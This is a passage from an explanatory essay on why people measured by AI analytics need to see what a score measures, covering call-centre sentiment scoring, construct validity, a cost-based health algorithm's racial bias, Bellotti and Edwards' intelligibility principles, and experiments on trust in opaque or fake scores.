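# Intelligibility and accountability of AI-based analytics: why users need to see what a system is measuring

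## What an analytics score is and what it stands for

AI-based analytics are software systems that record what people do and report a score or label about them. They may analyse a phone call, a lesson, a counselling session or a written message, and produce a percentage, a count of good teaching moves, or a tag such as "negative tone". The person the score is about (the measured person) may read it, but often someone else does, such as a manager.

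Call centres have gone furthest with this. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, the automatic rating of speech as positive or negative. The software covers every call, whereas supervisors used to listen to a sample. Legal advice lines have begun to do the same. The Guardian, citing a whistleblower, reported in October 2026 that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and probate, has an AI system assess more than 50 aspects of each client call and send pass and fail marks to managers. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, quotes the firm's reply that the reviews keep standards consistent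 and keep "empathy" at the heart of the service. CapRadio's *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports that call-centre nurses at the US health company Kaiser think their monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety.

Most analytics measures of teaching detect "talk moves", the things a teacher says to draw out students' reasoning. In a more ambitious project, researchers in the United States are testing whether commercial AI tools can assess "professional noticing", a teacher's skill at observing how a student tackles a problem and deciding what to do next (Narang, *Can AI Tell How Well Teachers Notice?*, November 2026). For people who give talks, PowerPoint now has a built-in AI coach, which one reviewer found no fun to use but potentially helpful (Ofgang, *PowerPoint's Speaker Coach Is A Harsh But Mostly Helpful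 AI Mentor*, 2026). In counselling, a research system called CORE-MI rates recorded sessions.

AI note-takers are a borderline case. *AI Note-Takers at Work* (Social Europe, 2026) describes tools that join video calls, record them and transcribe them. A tool that does only this has all the data it would need to score each speaker, but it has not produced a score.

### From a recording to a number

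One example comes from a power company's call centre in China. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week there and interviewed 13 agents about a new AI assistant. The assistant transcribes each call as it happens and alerts the agent when the customer's tone seems bad. The agent is therefore reading a measurement of the customer.

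An analytics score starts with a recording of the call, which is already incomplete. It doesn't show the speakers' faces, and at this centre parts of the audio sometimes went missing as the call came in. Software then turns the sound into features, which are quantities a program can calculate with, such as words, pauses, pitch or loudness. The words come from a speech recogniser, and this one often failed on strong accents and on Cantonese. It also failed to transcribe some long calls in full. One agent described calls of over 30 minutes for which the system transcribed only the first 10 or 15. These tended to be calls in which a customer was upset or had many questions, so any measure of emotion that relied on the transcripts would have the least complete data for the most emotional calls.

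Choosing some features also means leaving others out. Most research on classroom speech analyzes only the words, but *AI-Driven Analytics of Team-Teaching Talk* (2026) cites evidence that prosody (the pitch and rhythm of a voice) reveals how teachers adapt their delivery in ways a transcript cannot capture.

Next, a model combines the features into an output, using a rule that connects sounds or words to a quality of the person. That rule is not in the recording. One agent said the emotion alert "merely judges by volume level" and often flagged normal volume as a bad attitude. The agent was guessing about the mechanism, and the researchers did not inspect the software. If the guess is right, the alert treats loudness as hostility, and that link came from its designers, since a decibel reading measures only volume.

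In teaching tools, the rule usually comes from people who labelled examples. *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) describes TalkMoves, a dataset in which researchers annotated ten kinds of classroom utterance, such as a teacher encouraging students to explain their ideas. Language models then learned to sort new utterances into the same kinds. Every later score therefore reflects the annotators' judgement and the peculiarities of the classrooms they worked from. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) notes that the accuracy of such measures depends on how closely a new setting resembles the training data, and that they show whether a teacher made a move but not how well the teacher made it.

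The interface then displays a result that leaves out most of the detail. Suppose a firm marks each call pass or fail on 50 points, weights them equally and shows managers the percentage. Two agents could each fail ten points, with none in common, and both score 80 per cent. The display also gives the result a name, which affects how managers interpret it. A manager who sees a loudness reading under the heading "attitude" will think about attitude rather than loudness.

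Finally, someone decides whether to act on the result. At the power company, most agents ignored the emotion tags because they could hear the customer's mood themselves. British union representatives, however, told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. Managers and software suppliers typically assure staff that the system analyses only the technical content of a call, but many of the representatives suspect that tone also counts or that the software is sensitive to accents. Agents cannot check because they cannot see the criteria.

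### Construct, proxy and validity

The agents suspect that the number on the screen measures something other than what its name suggests. Social scientists have terms for this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought them to computer science.

A *construct* is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, teacher effectiveness or empathy. People have to infer it from things they can observe, and a *measurement model* is a statement of how those things relate to the construct. In the simplest kind of model, a single observable quantity, called a *proxy*, stands in for the construct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that uses a person's average salary over the last three years as its measure of "employee quality". Developers make many such choices for convenience. In the doctoral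 thesis *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) complains that developers build on whatever data they already have.

Jacobs and Wallach take income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Write *s* for a person's status, *i* for their true income, and *î* for the income figure in the system. Anyone who reads status straight off that figure is making two assumptions:

*s* = *i* (status and income are the same thing)

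*î* = *i* (the income figure contains no error)

Together these assumptions give *s* = *î*, but either can fail without the other. An artist with a fortune and low earnings has a higher status than their income suggests, even if the income figure is exact. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system could misstate a claimant's income even though it added up their wages correctly. It totalled wages over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

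More data and better instruments can fix a noisy figure, but a system can compute a score without error and still measure the wrong thing. If readings of a person's height scatter evenly around the true value, their average converges on the true height as the number of readings grows. With enough readings, an engineer can likewise measure the loudness of a call very precisely and still not know whether the caller was hostile.

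Jacobs and Wallach therefore want two kinds of check. *Reliability* is whether similar inputs give similar outputs, including at different times. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects its construct rather than something else. Their running example is the value-added model, which many US school districts use to estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. One widely used version, EVAAS, treats a student's score in a subject roughly as

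student's score = average score for the state or district + Σ (share of teaching time × teacher's effect)

where the sum runs over the student's current and earlier teachers. The formula is tidy, and it leaves no room for anything else that might affect a child's test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, received 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. It is very unlikely that Clifford's teaching changed that much, so the model was probably picking up something else. A steady score would not have proved much either, since a measure can be steadily wrong.

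Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | What to check | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, counts arrests in place of crimes |
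| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had a low score and excellent reviews from principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it help to predict related facts that are not among its inputs? | Height should give some indication of weight |
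| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers expect of the construct? | People of higher status tend to be healthier, but wealthy students with low incomes break the pattern when income is the proxy |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Districts tied jobs to the scores, and teachers began to "teach to the test" |

Convergent validity is easy to get wrong because two tools that share a bad proxy will agree with each other. A firm that checked one loudness-based emotion tag against another would be falsely reassured. Content validity is hard because people disagree about what some constructs are. Empathy, for example, may mean feeling what a client feels, understanding it, or saying the right words. Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever measures a contested construct to state which understanding they have in mind, but do not require everyone to agree on it first. *Neither Valid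 nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that act as judges.

### The health-care score that predicted cost

The best evidence on how a well-computed score can go wrong comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses insurance records rather than recordings of behaviour, but it follows the same chain from data to features, model, score and action.

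The algorithm uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically, and doctors get a prompt to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for this kind of study, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its target (the quantity its makers trained it to predict) and the patients' later medical records.

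The researchers first compared patients' scores with their health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than White patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

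This happened because the algorithm's target was the next year's medical costs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5 per cent of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm would therefore have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs, and the industry did check such tools in this way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

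Cost reflects the care patients receive, which may differ from the care they need. It looks like a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people generally receive more care. However, Black patients generated 1,801 dollars less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, jobs, child care, discrimination and mistrust of the health system, but do not work out how much each contributes. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately has to reproduce this gap, whatever its causes, so improving its accuracy would not have helped. The fault showed up only when someone compared what the score predicted with what the hospital wanted to know. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the score lacked both discriminant validity, because it tracked race in a way that need does not, and predictive validity, because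 patients with equal scores were not equally healthy.

Tests of different targets support this diagnosis. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent when the target was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer reran the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

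The doctors involved had corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have made that 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The repair also relies on a proxy, a count of chronic conditions, and the researchers concede that there is no single precise way to measure health. The count omits undiagnosed illnesses, which are presumably more common among people with poor access to care, so it may understate the gap. It is still a much closer measure of need than a bill is.

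### What a user may want to know

A user may have three questions about a score: what it measures, how the system computes it, and whether it is right. They can know one answer without knowing all three. For example, the full mathematics of COMPAS, the court tool, are not readily available, but its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. A defendant who knows only this can object that the police make false arrests and that many crimes lead to no arrest. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Vaughan and Wallach make a similar point about a teacher whose rating changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and school administrators who knew that could have trusted it less without following the calculation.

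Whether a score is right depends on what it is supposed to measure. The care algorithm predicted cost accurately, so a hospital that asked the vendor for accuracy figures would have received good ones, even though the algorithm was wrong about need.

Researchers use several overlapping words for helping users with these questions, and usage varies a good deal. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers and found that writers often swap the terms freely while assuming different things about users. Some rough distinctions are still useful:

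- *Intelligibility* is a system's ability to show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it, a sense that goes back to Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards in 2001.
- *Transparency* is usually broader and takes in openness about how developers built a system, what they assumed and where its limits lie.
- *Interpretability* tends to concern the model itself, and whether a person can make sense of its inner workings, sometimes at a level that only experts can use.
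- *Explainability* usually means that the system gives users reasons for its outputs, whereas work on intelligibility more often has users asking the questions.

Vaughan and Wallach count intelligibility as one component of transparency and note that the European Commission's expert group on AI calls this component explainability. Springer complains that public calls for transparency leave out what a system would have to do to meet them.

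The choice of word matters less than which parts of a system it covers. If the care algorithm had been a short formula with every weight visible, a doctor could have followed each step from claims to score and still missed the problem, because the weights would have been good ones for predicting cost. Vaughan and Wallach argue that intelligibility should extend beyond the model to the dataset and performance measures. Those were the places to look in the hospital's case, because the algorithm was trained to predict cost and its accuracy was measured against cost.

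## Bellotti and Edwards on intelligible systems and accountable users

In 2001 the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* published a special issue on context-aware computing, the design of software that uses sensors to detect and respond to people's situations. The main article described a toolkit for building such software quickly, and other researchers wrote replies. In one reply, *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center argued that the toolkit would produce software that could not show the people it affected what it was doing and why.

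Bellotti and Edwards had in mind systems that tracked people around offices, inferred who was in a meeting and forwarded phone calls to the nearest desk. These systems did not score anyone, but they acted on conclusions about people drawn from sensor readings, so most of the argument also applies to analytics.

### The toolkit and the objection to it

In *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping*, Dey, Abowd and Salber observed that developers of context-aware software often wrote the code for a particular sensor straight into their application, which made the code hard to reuse or change. Makers of graphical interfaces had already solved a similar problem with widgets, ready-made components such as menus and scrollbars. A program with a menu works the same way whether the user points with a mouse or a pen. Dey, Abowd and Salber wanted sensors to be interchangeable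 in the same way.

In their toolkit, a *context widget* collects readings from a sensor and passes them on in a standard form. An *interpreter* turns readings into a more abstract conclusion, an *aggregator* gathers what the widgets report about one person or place, and a *service* carries out an action such as sending an email. The application built on these components receives the results. For example, one widget may detect who is in a room while another measures the sound level. If several people are present and the sound level is high, an interpreter can infer that a meeting is probably going on. The application receives that conclusion and might hold everyone's calls.

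Several people and a lot of noise could also be a birthday party. Bellotti and Edwards complained that this design leaves applications "ignorant" of how they got their picture of the world. The application has only the conclusion, not the head count, sound level or rule behind it, so it can't show users why the phone has stopped ringing.

Bellotti and Edwards saw little harm in hiding the details of sensing from an application that merely reports where an object is. Problems arise when the application interprets human activity and acts on people's behalf. The application also deals with the user directly, so it is the natural place to ask what the user wants when a reading is ambiguous. They therefore wanted designers to build explanations into the widgets and interpreters. At a conference, for instance, people might want to know whether their devices have begun sharing notes because of an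 infrared link, which needs a line of sight, or a radio link, which needs only proximity.

The charge of ignorance is a little too strong. Dey and colleagues say that widgets hide sensor details only by default, and that an application can request the type of sensor, how it acquires data, and its resolution and accuracy. That information would settle the question about infrared and radio. It would help less with the meeting example, where the weak point is the rule for inferring a meeting, because even an accurately measured noise could come from a party. The default also matters. The toolkit's selling point was that developers would not have to think about such details, so presumably many would never have requested them.

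Two years later, people from both sides of the dispute, including Edwards, Bellotti and Dey, revisited the toolkit as a case study in *Stuck in the Middle* (Edwards et al., 2003). They conceded that the comparison with graphical widgets "breaks down", because developers often use sensors for which no standard driver exists and so have to deal with the details anyway. That problem affects programmers, but they also reported one much closer to the original objection. As applications grew more complex, users struggled to see how the context led to the application's actions. This is weak support for the objection, though, because developers had simulated many of the sensors in the complex applications, and Edwards and colleagues partly blamed the amount of fakery for the users' confusion. The applications that people kept using were simple ones, such as a board showing who was in the building.

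The architectural point has held up better in general form. Edwards, Newman and Poole (2010), in *The Infrastructure Problem in HCI*, use the term "constrained possibilities" for cases where the underlying software rules out something an interface designer would like to offer. Firms that buy analytics can face this problem. If a supplier's emotion model returns only the word "negative", no redesign of the firm's dashboard will show agents whether their volume or their words produced the tag.

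### The thermostat

Bellotti and Edwards use the example of an air conditioner to argue that systems should make their reasoning visible. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature, but it cannot determine when the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. Some people like a warmer home than others, and two people who live together may compromise or keep undoing each other's changes to the heat. Someone may also find their usual setting stifling after a jog. The system therefore has a thermostat that people set for themselves.

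A typical thermostat also shows roughly what temperature the system is set to maintain. If the room feels very hot and the display shows a reasonable setting, the occupant can work out that something is wrong with the cooling. If the display shows 30 degrees, they will probably suspect instead that somebody changed the setting. They can do this without understanding refrigeration, by comparing how the room feels with the temperature on the display. If the display were hidden or missing, the cooling would work just as well, but the occupant could no longer tell a broken system from a badly set one.

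A call-centre agent who is given only a "fail" for attitude can't see what the software measured or what standard the firm set. The software may have misinterpreted the call, or it may have measured the call correctly against an odd standard. The agent can't tell which, and so doesn't know whether to report a fault or challenge management about the standard.

### The two definitions

Bellotti and Edwards ask for two things. The first is *intelligibility*, which means that systems that act on what they infer about the context must be able to show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about ...". In the meeting example, the system would show that it had detected five people and a high sound level, that it had used badge detectors, a microphone and a rule about noisy rooms, and that it was holding calls as a result.

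The second is *accountability*. Context-aware systems "must enforce user accountability" when they use inferences about the social context to "mediate user actions that impact others". If one person does something to another through the system, the system has to show who acted and what they did.

This requirement grew out of experience with office cameras. Bellotti and Sellen (1993), in *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, described RAVE, a network that put a camera, microphone, monitor and speakers in every office of a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, England. Colleagues could "glance" into each other's offices over a one-way video link that lasted a few seconds. The person inside can see someone who looks round a real door but could not see who was glancing over RAVE, so the designers added sounds to mark the beginning and end of each glance. Bellotti and Sellen call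 the loss of such cues *disembodiment*. They use *dissociation* for cases in which people can see the result of an action but not who did it, as when words change in a shared text editor and nobody can tell who is changing them. Bellotti and Sellen were less worried about spies than about well-meaning colleagues who intruded without realising it.

People can find it unsettling when others open their files, even if they have agreed to it. Bellotti and Edwards describe a system at Apple that played sounds when other users opened the public folders on someone's hard drive. The owners had chosen to share these folders, but some still felt invaded once they could hear how often strangers opened them.

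Analytics software usually reveals more about the people it measures than about the people who use the measurements. A call center agent's calls are recorded and scored, but a manager who opens those scores may leave no trace that the agent can see. Under Bellotti and Edwards's 2001 definition of accountability, the software should tell the agent who looked at the scores and what they did with them.

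### How the meaning of accountability changed

The word "accountable" came to computing partly from sociology, where it had a technical meaning that Dourish and Button (1998) explain for designers in *On "Technomethodology"*. Ethnomethodology, a school of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded, studies how people make their everyday actions recognisable to one another. An action is accountable if others can observe it and report what it is. "Hello" at the start of a conversation is recognisably a greeting, but elsewhere it might be a request for attention or a howl of derision. Dourish and Button add in a footnote that this sense has nothing to do with taking someone to task, and that the word had already confused people in their field.

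Bellotti and Edwards use "accountability" in a way that falls somewhere between the two meanings. They want users to be visible to each other, as in the sociological sense, but their reason is that visible people are less likely to behave badly, which brings in responsibility. They also apply the word to machines, though they don't suggest that software can take the blame for anything. In their summary they write that context-aware systems must be accountable "and so must their users", and in their conclusion they refer to the accountability of "the system itself". By this they mean that a system can give an account of its interpretations and actions, which is close to what they call intelligibility.

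Later writers on "algorithmic accountability" usually mean that the organisations that build or use a system must justify what it does and answer for the consequences. In this sense, a landlord who locks a thermostat at 28 degrees can be accountable, but the thermostat can't. This change in meaning suits analytics, where the person being measured may never use the software. Making users visible to each other does little for an agent whose low score came from a developer's choice of proxy and an employer's choice of pass mark.

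In practice, either of the two senses can also be present without the other. A scoring tool could show every criterion and weight to an agent who has nobody to complain to. A firm could also accept full responsibility, including any legal duties, for a score that no one there can explain.

Making users visible raises a further difficulty, which Suchman, a colleague at the same Xerox laboratory, had identified eight years before the essay. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, she examined The Coordinator, an office system built on the idea that utterances are acts, such as requests and promises, which software can sort by the speaker's intent. She argued that this approach carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over an organisation's members. Visibility may restrain nosy colleagues of equal rank, but between a manager and an agent it can simply add to the manager's power. The 2001 definition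 does not separate these cases, although Bellotti and Edwards ask elsewhere in the essay for special care where users' interests conflict.

### Principles, questions and control

Bellotti and Edwards turn their two requirements into four design principles. In their view, a designer may drop a principle, but should do so deliberately, after weighing it against another concern such as response time.

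1. Inform users of what the system can currently do and how it understands the situation. When a system picks up someone's mobile device, for example, the owner should find out that this has happened and what it means.
2. Provide feedback. This includes "feedforward", which tells users what will happen if they do something, and confirmation of what they are doing and have done.
3. Disclose who people are and what they are doing, particularly when they share information that is not public.
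4. Give users control over actions by the system or by other people that affect them, and defer to them, especially where there is a conflict of interest.

PEPYS, a system at the Cambridge laboratory, broke the second principle completely. It recorded people's activities and drew conclusions about them, many of them wrong, without giving any feedback at the time. One of the essay's two authors volunteered to use it, then discovered that it had already been tracking her movements before she signed up. Some researchers at the laboratory reacted badly to PEPYS, even though they worked among cameras and were presumably more tolerant of such monitoring than most people.

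The essay also lists four questions people need answered about information concerning them. The questions come from Bellotti and Sellen, who set out what people should be able to find out and control for each one. The last column of the table applies the questions to a scored phone call.

| Question | What people should be able to find out | What they should be able to control | Example for a call-centre agent |
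|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | What information about them enters the system, and when | What they give out, and when | Does the software record tone as well as words? |
| Construction | What happens to the information inside, including storage, processing and combination with other data | What the system does with it, through defaults and permissions | How does a raised voice become "negative"? |
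| Accessibility | Which people and programs can see or use it | Who has access to what | Can a manager hear the call or only see the score? |
| Purpose | What others want it for, though people may have to infer this | Nothing by technical means, but they can exert social pressure | Does the score affect pay? |

Construction is the difficult part for an analytics score because it includes the step from proxy to construct. A notice that "this call may be recorded" covers capture but not construction, which is the part of the process an agent is most likely to dispute.

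According to the entry for purpose, no setting can enforce a purpose, because purposes lie outside the system. A firm may introduce scores for coaching, and its software may show agents exactly how it computes them, but nothing in the interface can stop the firm from using the same scores in next year's pay review.

Control raises an obvious objection, which Bellotti and Edwards put to themselves. If a system must always defer to its users, they will either have to do everything themselves or spend the day answering pop-up questions. They reply that good control is a matter of how easily people get the outcome they want, and that the right amount of involvement depends on how much doubt there is:

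- If there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system can act, provided that the user has an effective way to correct it.
- If there is significant doubt, the user should be able to confirm the action first.
- If there is no real basis for an inference, the system should offer a choice of actions.

Their example of a system that gets this wrong is AutoCorrect in Microsoft Word. Most of its corrections, such as fixes to common typing errors, bother few people, but users are infuriated when they struggle to stop or reverse changes they don't want. AutoCorrect also treats every case as if there were only slight doubt, and never asks for confirmation or offers alternatives.

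The three strategies depend on somebody estimating the doubt correctly, and asking a person to confirm an action works only if they can see what might be wrong with it. The health-care algorithm in the previous section used something like the first two strategies: the highest scores led to automatic places, and somewhat lower ones to a prompt for the doctor. But the serious doubt was about the choice of cost as a target, and a doctor could not have seen that from a patient's score.

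### Whether heavy interpretation was "destined to fail"

At the end of the essay, Bellotti and Edwards predict that systems that hold simplistic representations of the context and rely on clever machine interpretation to compensate are "destined to fail". They prefer systems that keep a rich record of the situation, impose no interpretation on it and leave the decision to the user.

The prediction that such systems would fail was wrong if failure means that nobody would buy them, since sentiment analysis has spread in call centres. Many of these systems do misjudge people, but that is a different claim, and more accurate software could correct some of those errors. It is more useful to ask which of the reasons behind the prediction still hold.

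One reason was that machines could not interpret ordinary human situations. *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, an opinion piece published the following year in Communications of the ACM, gives examples. A driver leaves the engine of a rented car running, gets out to buy a newspaper, and the car locks its doors. A screensaver starts during a sales pitch and covers the slide that the clients are reading. A child over eight could explain what was wrong, but engineers at the time could only add another rule, and then another when that one failed.

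This reason is much weaker now. Current language models can explain why a car should not lock its driver out, and with a transcript they can usually tell a meeting from a birthday party. The jogger is no longer a strong example either, because a system with access to a fitness tracker and a few weeks of thermostat settings could probably learn to cool the house after a run.

The couple who disagree about the heating pose a different problem. Even if a system measures the temperature perfectly and knows for certain that one of them wants 19 degrees and the other wants 24, it still needs a rule for choosing a temperature. It could set the heating to 21.5, which may suit neither of them, or favour whoever pays the bill or whoever is ill. Each rule depends on a judgment about whose comfort counts, which no sensor can supply. The essay uses both the jogger and the couple as evidence that people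 are unpredictable, but the problem would remain even if the couple were entirely predictable.

An agent at a legal advice line might spend four minutes listening to a bereaved client before turning to the forms. One supervisor may give the call top marks for empathy, while another marks it down because they think an empathetic agent would have spared the client a long call. Both heard every word correctly, but they disagree about what empathy requires. A model trained on the first supervisor's ratings could reproduce them almost perfectly, and it would then apply that supervisor's standard to everyone. Better inference makes the score match someone's judgement more closely, which gives agents more reason to ask whose judgement it is.

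In earlier research, Bellotti and Edwards had found that many people were not comfortable sharing their notes and might want to decide who could see them and when. Even if a system correctly predicts that someone would agree to share notes with a particular colleague, that person has not given permission. Permission matters much less for turning on a desk lamp, which few people would want to authorise every time, than for sharing private notes or a performance score.

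The control strategies have held up better than the prediction. They let a system act more freely as doubt decreases, so a designer who follows them can give the system more work as its inferences improve. They don't imply that heavy interpretation has to fail.

Bellotti and Edwards's alternative, showing people the evidence and letting them interpret it, also has drawbacks. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM describes an imaginary phone that tells callers that Lee has been sitting still somewhere dark and noisy for 45 minutes. The caller can guess that Lee is at the theatre, and shares some responsibility for interrupting. The idea is attractive, but it reveals more about Lee to every caller than a plain "busy" would. It also scales badly, because a manager with thousands of calls to review can't interpret the cues in each one, which is largely why firms buy scores.

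Progress in inference has also made systems harder to explain to users. The toolkit's rule for detecting a meeting can be stated in one sentence, so an application with access to the rule could have displayed it. Later researchers developed types of question, such as "why?" and "why not?", that let users ask for the relevant part of a system's reasoning. But a large model that has learned from examples may contain no short rule like the toolkit's. Even with full access to the model, which is what Bellotti and Edwards wanted from the toolkit, an application may have nothing short enough to display.

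## How people treat a score they cannot see into

If a model has no short rule to display, the easiest option for a designer is to show only the score. Several experiments have examined how people judge such scores. In some of them, the score was not based on anything, so if people believed it, its accuracy was not the reason.

### A mood meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write on a web page about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter moved as they typed. Its caption falsely described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative the writing was. Whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, the program moved the gauge up or down at random, with a small bias that made it drift slowly towards one end. Because the gauge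 ignored short words, the software seemed to skip uninformative ones such as "the" and "of".

Twelve people tried the gauge. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called it accurate as called it inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge that this was a small pilot, and the figure shouldn't carry much weight. Four of the twelve were the researchers' contacts, who mainly helped to fix the wording and presentation, and the system changed after each of them used it. The other eight were volunteers from a Reddit forum. Nobody saw the same gauge under a different description, so the study can't show how much of the belief came from the mention of an algorithm. A gauge that drifts one way or the other will also be right for about half its users by chance, which may explain some of the high ratings.

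The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. Several people deliberately tested the meter. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that the algorithm was "obviously thinking family = nice". Two rises in a row will happen by chance about one time in four, but five will happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so a longer test would probably have shown that the gauge was moving by chance. Typing "father" several times would have been a better test, because the gauge would have risen sometimes and fallen at other times for the same word. This participant eventually decided that the meter was wrong, but only after working out a theory of how it interpreted words.

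Other people explained away the meter's misses, and counted both movement and lack of movement in its favour. One added a few positive words to the end of a gloomy paragraph, saw that the meter hardly responded, and found its insensitivity "somewhat impressive". Another wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". A third began by calling the meter somewhat inaccurate, since one of their three events had been negative, but by the next sentence had decided it was "rather accurate".

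Three participants went further and wrote as if the algorithm could detect feelings that their words didn't express. One rated the mood of their own writing as 3, while the meter gave it a 1. They commented that "strictly from the writing" the reading should have been close to neutral, but that the week had been emotionally hard. Someone who thinks this way will find it very difficult to notice when the meter is wrong, because they can take a reading that doesn't match the text as an accurate measure of how they felt.

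Springer and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias and partly to people's tendency to judge a message by the apparent authority of its source when they can't assess its content. The participants couldn't see how the algorithm worked but had been told it was intelligent, so they looked for evidence that it was.

### Personality profiles and flattering predictions

Unlike the E-meter, KnowMe might have deserved people's trust. It was a working app that inferred people's personalities from their Facebook or Twitter posts. It sorted their words into categories that earlier research had linked to five personality traits and five basic values, gave each person a percentile rank on each trait and value, and described the most pronounced results in a paragraph. Jeffrey Warshaw, then a psychology graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and several colleagues showed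 18 volunteers from a Bay Area business their own profiles. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, all but one agreed that the app had captured their personality well, even though some rarely posted.

The KnowMe app let people correct their profiles. *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), the research paper on the app, reports that participants felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. They hesitated even when they disagreed with a description or thought it unflattering. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

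This deference is odd, because the volunteers had known themselves all their lives and the app had analysed only some tweets. It makes more sense for the percentiles. People may know that they like parties, but they can't easily tell whether they are more extroverted than 70 per cent of the population, and software that has compared many people might be able to. That is a reason to hesitate before rejecting a percentile, but a much weaker reason to accept a description of themselves that seems false.

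The volunteers' agreement is also poor evidence that the profiles were right. When the Good Times reporter tried the algorithm, the profile included "You are consistent; you enjoy familiar routines". Most people could probably find some truth in that. Psychologists call it the Barnum effect when people take vague statements that fit nearly everyone as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular.

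In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues tested how people respond when every statement is of this kind. They had 238 people answer questions about their birth and personality and then play a ten-round investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, a personality test and an AI model. The researchers had written all of them in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

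In the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, the flattering AI prediction had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 on a seven-point scale. The personality version was rated about the same, and the astrological one 0.66 points lower. Unflattering predictions were rated 1.19 points lower whatever their source, which puts the unflattering AI prediction at 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale. Similar people who read that they were impulsive were therefore roughly neutral, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing is too strong for the half who received bad news.

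People who said they were familiar with AI, astrology or personality psychology gave much the same validity ratings as everyone else, and so did people who think more analytically. People with stronger paranormal beliefs or a more favourable attitude to AI rated the AI predictions as more valid.

The difference in how people react to good and bad scores matters for workplace analytics. Suppose call-scoring software makes as many errors in agents' favour as against them. Agents with undeserved low marks will be more likely to doubt the software, while those with undeserved high marks will tend to find it plausible. A manager who judged the software by complaints would hear about only the errors against agents, and might well dismiss those complaints as resentment.

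### Feedback that changes what it claims to measure

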